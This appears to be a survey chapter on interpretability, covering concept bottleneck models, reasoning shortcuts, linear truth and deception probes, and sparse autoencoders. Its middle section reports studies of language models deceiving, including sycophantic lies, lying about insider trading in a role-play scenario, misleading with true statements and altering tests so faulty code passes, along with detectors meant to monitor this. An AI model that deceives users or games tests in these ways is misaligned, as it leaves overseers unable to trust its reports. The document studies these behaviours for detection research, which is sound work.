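For a bird with *b* = 3 and *w* = 1, all three descriptions give a score of 7, and they agree on every other bird too. The first makes the beak twice as important as the wings, and the second does the reverse. In the third, each concept is a blend with no ordinary name, although an analyst could easily name it after looking at a few high-scoring birds.

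The same works for any number of concepts. Let **c** be the list of concept scores, **w** the weights for a class, and *A* any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Then

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}=(\mathbf{w}^{\top}A^{-1})(A\mathbf{c}).$$

The scores *A***c** are a new set of concepts, and the adjusted weights give exactly the same predictions as before. The completeness score doesn't change either, because the function *g* in its definition can first undo the mixing. There are infinitely many such matrices, so if one list has a completeness of 1, infinitely many others do too.

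Random phrases are an extreme case of mixing. Each phrase measures where a picture lies along one direction in CLIP's 512-dimensional space. Measurements along 512 independent directions are enough to recover all 512 of CLIP's numbers for the picture, so a linear classifier can make the same predictions from either set. Wang and Paschke prove that classes separable by flat boundaries will very probably stay separable once the number of random concepts is proportional to the number of dimensions. In practice fewer were enough, and 64 random phrases already gave about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

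In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define what a good description needs in addition to correct predictions. A person should reach the same result whether they translate the model's answer into human terms or translate its concepts first and then reason to an answer. The translation must also be *sound*, meaning that each word refers to the same objects before and after. Translating "red" as "rubrum", the Latin for red, is sound, but translating it as "unum", the Latin for one, is not. Someone who uses the swapped description of the hawk would predict the model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about which birds have curved beaks.

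### Reasoning shortcuts

Mixing and swapping keep all the information in the concepts, but a model can also give correct answers with concepts that have lost some of it. Marconato, Teso and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), which studies models that detect concepts with a neural network and then apply a human-written rule. For instance, suppose the rule is that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

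Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let **c** be a true combination of concepts, β the rule that gives the answer, and α a function from each true combination to the one that the model reports. A reading α fits the training data perfectly if

$$\beta(\alpha(\mathbf{c}))=\beta(\mathbf{c})\quad\text{for every combination in the data.}$$

If the picture reveals the true concepts and these determine the answer, the number of functions α that pass is the number of ways a model that always commits to definite concepts can reach a perfect fit. If the only function that passes is the one that reports every concept correctly, a perfect fit guarantees the intended concepts. If more than one passes, accuracy on the training data can't distinguish them.

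Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. A model sees a photograph of both switches, reports the position of each, and applies this rule to its report. The switches have four possible combinations of positions, and the model can report any of the four for each true combination, so there are 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 possible readings. For each true combination, two of the four reports give the right answer about the lamp, so 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 readings always give the right answer, including one that mistakes "up" for "down" and "down" for "up" on both switches.

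The table shows how additional information reduces the count. The last column assumes the model reads each switch separately, so its output for one can't depend on the other. In the third row, the model must also predict whether a bell rings, which happens only when both switches are up.

| What the model must get right | Readings left | Readings left if it reads each switch separately |
|---|---|---|
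| Nothing | 256 | 16 |
| The lamp | 16 | 2 |
| The lamp and the bell | 4 | 1 |
| The lamp and the left switch | 1 | 1 |

Concept bottleneck models have more freedom because they also learn the rule. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues extended the analysis to them in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). They count a model as correct if its concepts match the human ones after being reordered and having their values renamed, and its rule compensates for those changes. Under similar assumptions, they prove that if the task allows no shortcuts, any model that fits the data perfectly is correct in this sense.

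In the lamp example, 256 readings and 16 possible rules give 4,096 combinations, of which 168 always predict the lamp correctly. Only eight of these match the human concepts up to order and naming, so the other 160 are shortcuts. One shortcut shows leakage in its purest form, because its first concept is the answer itself (whether the lamp is on) and its second is always "down".

Exact counts like these are possible because the example has two yes-or-no concepts and a known rule. With 112 bird attributes, nobody can list the possible readings, and real models rarely fit their data perfectly. The theorems still show that high accuracy alone can't rule out shortcuts, but they don't establish how often shortcuts occur in practice, and training may make some readings more likely than others.

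### Information that can break the tie

The table for the lamp shows the main remedies, the most direct of which is to label concepts. Labels for the left switch were enough to determine the right one too, because its position follows from the lamp and the left switch. In most real tasks, the answer reveals much less about the remaining concepts, so more of them need labels.

Labels also have to come from pictures in which the concept varies independently of the features that usually accompany it. The bottleneck models trained on CUB's voted labels could predict wing colour from the head because the two always varied together. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that a concept trained on labels for "has stripes" may rely on the background or another texture.

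An intervention creates such cases on purpose. If someone edits a photograph so that only the hawk's beak becomes more curved, only "curved beak" should change under the original description. Under the swapped description, only "dark wings" should change, and under the mixed one, both concepts should. The person still has to decide what counts as changing one thing. On the Othello board, flipping a disc changed both its colour and its owner, so the intervention could not separate those two vocabularies.

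The third kind of information is an assumption about how the concepts behave. For example, reading each switch separately cut the possible readings of the lamp from 16 to 2 without any labels. Another common assumption is that each class depends on only a few concepts. If the hawk score were 2*b*, the original description would need one concept and the mixed one would need two, since 2*b* = *u* + *v*. But if the score were *b* + *w*, the same assumption would favour the blend *u*. This assumption helps only if people's concepts are the ones that make the task simple.

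Wang and Paschke build an assumption of this kind into the model. They arrange the classes in a tree, for example with animals and vehicles on separate branches, and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. The tree prevents explanations like the one their ordinary bottleneck model gave for a picture of a cat, which used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy with chosen phrases but only 76.5% with random ones, so accuracy became a much better test of the concept list. Most of this gap seems to arise because four branching points had to share 60 phrases. When each branching point received as many random phrases as the ordinary model had in total, the tree was about as accurate as that model.

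Colamonaco and colleagues instead let people check the concepts after training. Their model cuts a picture into parts and compares each part with a set of learned examples called prototypes. Each prototype can be viewed as an image and has its own list of concepts, and the model gives each part the concepts of the prototype it resembles. A user who finds a wrongly described prototype can correct its concepts, delete it or add a new one. These corrections supply the same kind of information as concept labels, but people only have to judge the prototypes, not every training picture.

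## Probes for truth and deception in language models

People agree less on what counts as true or deceptive than on what counts as a curved beak in a bird photograph, so researchers who choose examples of truth or deception are also choosing a definition. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" describes events in a novel. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) labels this sentence true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard et al., 2025) labels statements of this kind "neither", because they have no truth value in the real world. Two probes trained on these labels could therefore classify the Frodo sentence differently, and each could be correct under the definition used to label its training data.

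### How to build a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, limited "truth" to simple factual statements, most of which they generated from templates:

| Type of statement | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a city | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." | True |
| Translation from Spanish | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." | False |
| Comparison of two numbers | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." | False |
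| Negation | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." | True |

They also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", and borrowed three collections of more varied statements from earlier work. They ran the statements through Llama-2 and recorded the activations at the end of each statement. As in the two-neuron zebra example, the direction *θ* is a difference of averages, in this case the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. They classify a new statement as true if its activations, minus the overall average, have a positive dot product with *θ*.

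Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model false translations, added a direction learned from city statements and their negations, and measured how readily the model called the translations true. This closed 85% of the gap between its answers for false and true translations. But a direction learned from text that was neither true nor false, labelled only by how predictable its last token was, closed 70% of the gap. True statements in the translation data are nearly always more predictable than false ones, so changing the model's answers doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

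Marks and Tegmark's definition excludes answers to questions, insincere opinions and falsehoods produced on request. They also acknowledge that their examples cannot separate "true" from "widely believed". Some labels depend on whom one asks. Russia claims Sevastopol, for example, so people disagree about which country the city is in. "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labeled true in one of the borrowed collections, which a botanist might accept but a cook might not.

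More examples would only partly solve this problem. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a probe learns to predict the label, and that researchers can label a statement confidently only if its truth is fairly settled. Such statements also tend to be easy to verify, socially acceptable and present in textbooks. Statements such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices" might help separate truth from these properties, but nobody can label them without taking a side. Common misconceptions are more useful, since experts can label them false even though many people believe them.

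### Negated statements

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth and changes little else. Levinstein and Herrmann used this to test probes on LLaMA 30B, a predecessor of Llama-2. The probes, which followed a design by Azaria and Mitchell, were small neural networks trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on some negations |
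|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The last column is a weak test of training on negations, because only about 550 of the roughly 16,600 training statements were negated. The middle column is more informative because its score of 37% is below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, which means the probes tended to get negated statements backwards.

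Marks and Tegmark suggest how this could happen. A model may represent both whether a sentence is true and how closely its words are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are. Suppose *t* is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *a* is +1 for closely associated words and −1 for others. The activations are (*t*, 2*a*) in an early layer, where association is the stronger signal, and (*t*, 0.5*a*) in a later one. A researcher who uses only sentences without "not" gets the direction (2, 4) in the early layer and (2, 1) in the later one.

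| Sentence | True? | Score, early layer | Score, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 10 | 2.5 |
| Paris is in Poland | No | −10 | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in France | No | 6 | −1.5 |
| Paris is not in Poland | Yes | −6 | 1.5 |

Both directions classify the first two sentences correctly, but the early layer's direction misclassifies both negated sentences. If the researcher trains on all four sentences, association averages out and the direction becomes (2, 0) in both layers, which depends only on truth.

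Real models behave similarly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 8 would conclude that the model has no general truth direction, while one who looked only at a middle layer might conclude that it has one.

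The best layer also depends on the statements. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became easy to read only in later layers for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for claims about how many cities in a list are in a given country. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

If labels cause these problems, a natural remedy is to look for truth without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a method called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher writes each question with both possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe *p* gives each version a probability of being true, and training minimises

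$$\sum_i\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 every time.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that these conditions don't single out knowledge. Let *h* be 1 if the question has some property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 if it doesn't. If *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) = *h* and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0. Both terms of the loss are then 0, so this probe scores as well as one that tracks the truth.

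The proof doesn't show which property training will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used film reviews, where the correct answer was whether the review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in data recovered the answer well. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The two standard methods now separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

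In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", chosen at random for each review. All three methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. A plot of the activations still showed information about the review itself, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. This is worrying because a model that processes text by many writers probably represents what various people believe as well as what is true.

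Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar result with plain statements and their negations. Their CCS probes satisfied the training conditions but were right only 50 to 57% of the time, and at two of the three layers they had mainly learned to detect the word "not".

Even when CCS works, it needs some labels, because it sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group contains the true answers. Researchers choose the assignment that gives more than 50% accuracy on labelled questions.

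### One truth direction or several

Other studies test whether a truth direction learned from one kind of example works on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, and that training on a mixture of tasks didn't solve the problem. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions learned from three sets of questions in five models, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.31. Both studies are about whether a model's answers are correct, which Marks and Tegmark had excluded from their definition of truth.

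A small cosine doesn't rule out a shared concept, though. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, a direction learned from science questions improved accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points in three of the models. Ying and colleagues suggest comparing directions with a measure that accounts for how the activations vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, the measure is

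$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

The new measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the correlation is 0.83, because the scores depend mostly on the first axis. Across pairs of datasets, the correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit follows partly from how the measure is defined, since a probe whose scores match those of an accurate probe must also be accurate.

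Ying and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. They failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55:

- **Sycophantic lies.** The model changes its answer to a science or mathematics question to match the opinion of a user who claims expertise.
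- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt says "Pretend you're a dishonest person", so the user expects false statements. Ying and colleagues therefore count a *true* statement as the lie.

The second label is easy to dispute, and reversing it would change an AUC of 0.55 to 0.45. Both are close to chance, so the probe fails with either label. But a probe trained on the inverted labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. With the opposite labels, its AUC would have been about 0.72, which would have looked like moderately good transfer.

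A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones. But the probe could also do well if the model had no single concept that covers all the datasets. For example, if factual truth lies along one axis and sycophancy along another, the direction (1, 1) could detect both. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility and warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

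*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason to expect some shared direction. A small artificial model developed a truth direction because true statements tended to appear near other true statements in its training text, so telling true from false helped it predict what came next.

### Changing the definition of "true"

Dies and colleagues varied the definition of "true". They used a probe with separate directions for true, false and neither, taken from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). First they trained it with only real-world truths labelled "true". Then they retrained it with fictional or invented statements also labelled "true", such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and checked whether it still classified the same real-world truths as true.

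Across 21 models, the typical share of true statements that the probe no longer classified as true was below 2% for city locations, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions. This is good evidence that a disagreement about fiction need not change how a probe classifies ordinary facts. But every statement in this test was true under both definitions, so the test is weaker evidence about statements whose truth people dispute.

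The models' own answers were much less stable. When Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements into the prompt before asking about a real one, the models typically rejected about half of the claims about city locations that they had previously accepted.

### Mistakes, lies, role-play and deception

A probe for deception needs a more complicated definition than a probe for truth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. Several other behaviours resemble it:

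| Behaviour | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Does the model aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Falsehood on request | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Role-play | Often | Unclear | Unclear |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes |
| Strategic deception | Usually | Usually | Yes |

A truth probe may be able to flag a mistake, but a statement that is true and misleading contains no falsehood for it to detect. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models could reliably deceive without saying anything false.

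Datasets for training or testing deception detectors label different parts of this table. *Liars' Bench* contains replies labelled as honest or as lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rule excludes most mistakes but includes falsehoods that the model was asked to tell. MASK, another test of honesty, counts a reply as dishonest if it contradicts what the model was told in its instructions.

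In a third scenario, the model plays a trading assistant called Alpha that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this scenario in their 2025 study of linear probes for strategic deception. Ying and colleagues cite that study as evidence that such probes can generalise well, but also report that probes from earlier work missed sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

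Smith and colleagues question whether the trading scenario is strategic deception. The model may treat the whole prompt as a request to play a character, in which case it isn't trying to mislead the real user. They have stronger evidence of role-play in MASK. In one of its scenarios, a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with fiction that described the agent's posture and tone of voice. This response would be labeled "dishonest", although writing a character who lies isn't lying.

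### Why the label depends on what the model believes

To call a false statement a lie, a researcher has to decide that the model believed something else. The usual method is to ask the same question in a neutral setting and treat that answer as the model's belief. This assumes that the belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. After prompts from the MASK benchmark, a request to stop role-playing nearly always made Gemini describe itself correctly again. They conclude that the plain instruction had changed what the model believed about itself, so its false claim was sincere.

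The same doubt applies to the sycophantic lies. If a user claims a doctorate in mathematics and disagrees with a model's answer, the model might change its answer to please the user or because an expert's opinion is evidence. Calling the new answer a lie assumes that the model changed it to please the user.

Intentions are also hard to establish. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers have a good idea of what an animal wants, so they can work out its beliefs from its actions, but they are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model.

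In an early version of another Liars' Bench test, the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help to build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which the dataset would label as deception, but then added that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation makes it unlikely that the wrong answer was meant to mislead the user.

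In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to obtain better labels by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checking those beliefs in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Cooney tested two activation probes, a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers, and a judge that reads the chain of thought. When prompts told models to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models. On the models whose lies came from training, only the judge still worked well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and honest replies, while the other three did much worse.

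The judge succeeded partly because of how Cooney checked the labels. The test included only models whose beliefs showed up in their written reasoning, which is what the judge reads. Cooney acknowledges this and concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Probes for a narrower purpose

A probe can be useful without capturing everything people mean by "truth" or "deception". Smith and colleagues agree that detecting deception in role-play could help developers find out why a system behaves unexpectedly. They also see value in building a detector for a specific behaviour that current models show, such as altering tests to make faulty code pass.

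They also consider detecting known falsehoods instead of deception. A model that deceives strategically must usually be able to say things it believes are false, so an investigator could ask follow-up questions and run the detector on the answers. This might also catch a model that misled the user with true statements, if a direct question then forced it to lie. But the researcher would still have to decide what the model believes and whether role-play counts.

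The best truth direction also depends on what it is used for. Ying and colleagues used truth directions to change a model's activations. Most of the narrow directions made the model slightly better at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction made it slightly worse. They suggest that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

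A detector can be useful for monitoring even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a model gives 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies, and a detector correctly classifies 82% of the lies and 82% of the honest replies. It flags 82 lies and 17,982 honest replies. Someone who reads only the flagged replies will find most of the lies by reading about 18% of all replies, but fewer than one in 200 of the flagged replies will be a lie.

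## Concepts found without labels, and how they get their names

A probe for deception depends on the definition of deception used to label its training data. Another approach is to find structure in the activations first and ask what it means afterwards. ACE did this with image segments, and contrast-consistent search tried it with truth. For language models, the most common tool of this kind is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned set. Nobody gives it a list of concepts, so its features might seem to be the language model's own concepts.

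The analyst gives up control of the word list but still picks the autoencoder's design, size and training text, all of which affect the features it finds. Somebody then has to describe those features in words.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *x* be the activations at one layer. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the method as two steps:

$$z=g(W^{\top}x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz+b_d.$$

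The first step, the encoder, multiplies the activations by learned weights *W*, adds offsets and applies a function *g* that sets most of the results to zero. This gives *z*, which has one number for each feature. There are usually many more features than activations. For example, a layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations, so an autoencoder eight times as wide has 32,768 features. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's direction (a column of *D*) by its number in *z* and adds up the results to get the rebuilt activations, *x̂*.

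Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to minimise

$$\sum_x\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\Big).$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could interpret the features.

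The formula for a sparse autoencoder contains three assumptions about concepts: each one is a direction, only a few are present at once, and they combine by addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use sparse autoencoders as their main example of a method that looks free of human theory but isn't. They don't consider this a fault, since no method can find structure without some assumption about it, though a wrong assumption can make the method miss a concept.

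### What each design can find

Designs differ mainly in the function *g*. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and JumpReLU sets all values below a positive threshold to zero. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and needs no penalty term. Hindupur and colleagues worked out the assumptions about concepts built into each design, and built a fourth, SpaDE, with different assumptions. SpaDE compares an activation with learned reference points and activates the features whose points are nearby.

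| Design | How concepts must be arranged for one feature to match one concept | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from all the others | Those that lie among other concepts |
| TopK | Concepts lie at different angles and have equal numbers of dimensions | Those with more than *k* dimensions |
| SpaDE | Concepts lie at a distance from each other | Those that are not separated by distance |

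A ReLU feature is active wherever its weighted sum is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. To test what this rules out, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line could cut off the clusters far from the centre, but not the ones close to it. They used the F<sub>1</sub> score to measure how well single features matched each cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored a perfect 1 for an outer cluster but never above 0.5 for an inner one, which is the score of a feature that covers the whole cluster and two others of the same size. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

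A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so any fixed *k* below 126 left at least one cluster poorly described. The other designs could use more features for clusters with more dimensions, and they explained more than 80% of the variation in nearly all of the clusters.

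These clusters were built to break particular assumptions, so the failures show what can go wrong, but not how often. Hindupur and colleagues therefore also trained all four designs on activations from DINOv2, an image model from Meta, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's features matched the classes best, with perfect scores for four of them, including "French horn" and "gas pump". But this test only measures how well each design recovers ten concepts that people had already named, and a design that scored worse may have found something else that the model represents. Hindupur and colleagues don't recommend SpaDE for every purpose, and note that it can produce overly narrow features.

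Adding more features helps only up to a point. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved that ReLU features cannot pick out some concepts, even in combination. If a concept's activations form a ring around those of another concept, any features that are active across the whole ring will also be active in the middle.

### Size, starting weights and training text

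A small autoencoder might have one feature for birds, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate features for hawks, sparrows and ducks. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It is a problem because features that merge concepts can also lower the loss, so a larger autoencoder doesn't just add detail to what a smaller one finds.

Suppose a model represents "scientist" and "German" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and its activation for Einstein is the sum of the two. An autoencoder with a feature for each concept rebuilds this activation exactly, with both active at 1, and incurs a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a single Einstein feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, also rebuilds it exactly, but that feature is active at √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. If the autoencoder has a spare feature and Einstein comes up often enough, training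 will favour the Einstein feature, even though the model has no separate concept of Einstein.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both problems in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be broken down further. They first moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features that were already there, but others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller autoencoder was incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first one had learned, and many of these turned out to be combinations. One feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The features of large autoencoders are therefore often compounds, and an analyst who chooses an autoencoder's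 size also chooses how fine-grained its features are.

Even with the size fixed, two runs can give different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than ReLU ones. The percentage depends on how similar two features must be to count as the same, but a result this low is hard to reconcile with the idea that each run recovers a fixed set of features in the model.

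An autoencoder's training text matters in much the same way as the probe dataset does for Network Dissection. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024), a preliminary study, examined a small chat model from the Qwen family. Other researchers had already found a direction in such models that controls whether they refuse a request. An autoencoder trained on general web text could not express this direction with a few readable features, while one trained on chatbot conversations did much better. Refusals are rare in web text, so an autoencoder trained on it gains little by giving them a feature. An analyst using only the web-text autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no clear concept of refusal.

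### Years and days in fragments

Some concepts take a range of values instead of being simply present or absent. Temperatures run from cold to hot, and the days of the week repeat in a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran sentences that varied in one such value through Llama-3.1-8B and plotted the activations. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called *manifolds*, with similar values close together. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the manifold's shape.

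An autoencoder could describe a circle of weekdays compactly. The circle lies in a plane, so a handful of directions that span the plane would be enough for all seven days. The autoencoder could also use a separate feature for each day.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs of autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text and kept only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. All five designs spread each curve over many features, some of which covered the same stretch. On the curve for calendar years, most autoencoders had some features for the last digit, each active every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone who saw only one of the last-digit features might call it "years ending in 7" and never learn that the model places years along a continuous curve.

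The analyst's settings affect how badly an autoencoder breaks up a curve. In a test on artificial data with 48 known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders described the shapes most compactly when about four features could be active at once. When fewer could be active, unrelated shapes had to share features, and when more could be active, several redundant features described each point. With a real model, nobody knows the right number in advance.

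The fragments may also explain why autoencoders learn different features in different runs. There are many ways to divide the same curve, and two runs could divide it differently while preserving its shape equally well. If so, the low overlap between runs overstates how much their descriptions of the model differ, but it is still a good reason not to treat a single feature as one of the model's concepts.

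Bhalla and colleagues tried to put the pieces back together. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be +1 when feature *i* is active and −1 when it is not. They fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the probability of each pattern of activity:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The numbers *h*<sub>i</sub> account for how often each feature is active on its own. *J*<sub>ij</sub> is positive if two features tend to be active together, and negative if each tends to exclude the other, as features for Tuesday and Wednesday might. The method groups features that have strong links, whether positive or negative. It recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which comparing the features' directions did not separate well. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which seems to track how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and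 colleagues consider the method a workaround, because features involved in several concepts blur the groups.

### Putting a feature into words

To name a feature, researchers usually read its top examples, as they do for neurons, or have a language model read them. They often check the label by having a language model predict, from the label alone, where the feature will be active in new text. As Šekrst and Geld note, this check does not distinguish a label for what the feature represents from a label for something that merely tends to accompany it, and the label may fail on different data, as any single label for neuron 221 in BERT would have.

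Labels are also limited to existing words. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, so naming a feature means finding an English word that picks out a similar set. If a feature is active for tigers and for cars, researchers call it polysemantic. On this view, they do so partly because English has no word for exactly that set. The feature may be an accidental mixture, or it may respond to something tigers and cars share that nobody has noticed.

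### Inventing new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such cases. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume too much. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word, such as "sentiment<sub>M</sub>" with an M for machine, would remind people that what the neuron tracks probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. Unlike a column of numbers, a word can also be combined with other words.

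Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea by adding a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google. Language models represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained only the new word's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged, so its answers to any prompt without the word stayed the same. Each training example was a prompt containing the word, with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

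The first new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test prompts when they used "ensure", but met them much more often when they used the new word.

The second word stood for diversity. Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Guessing at random finds the number within 10 tries 69% of the time and within 40 tries more than 99% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

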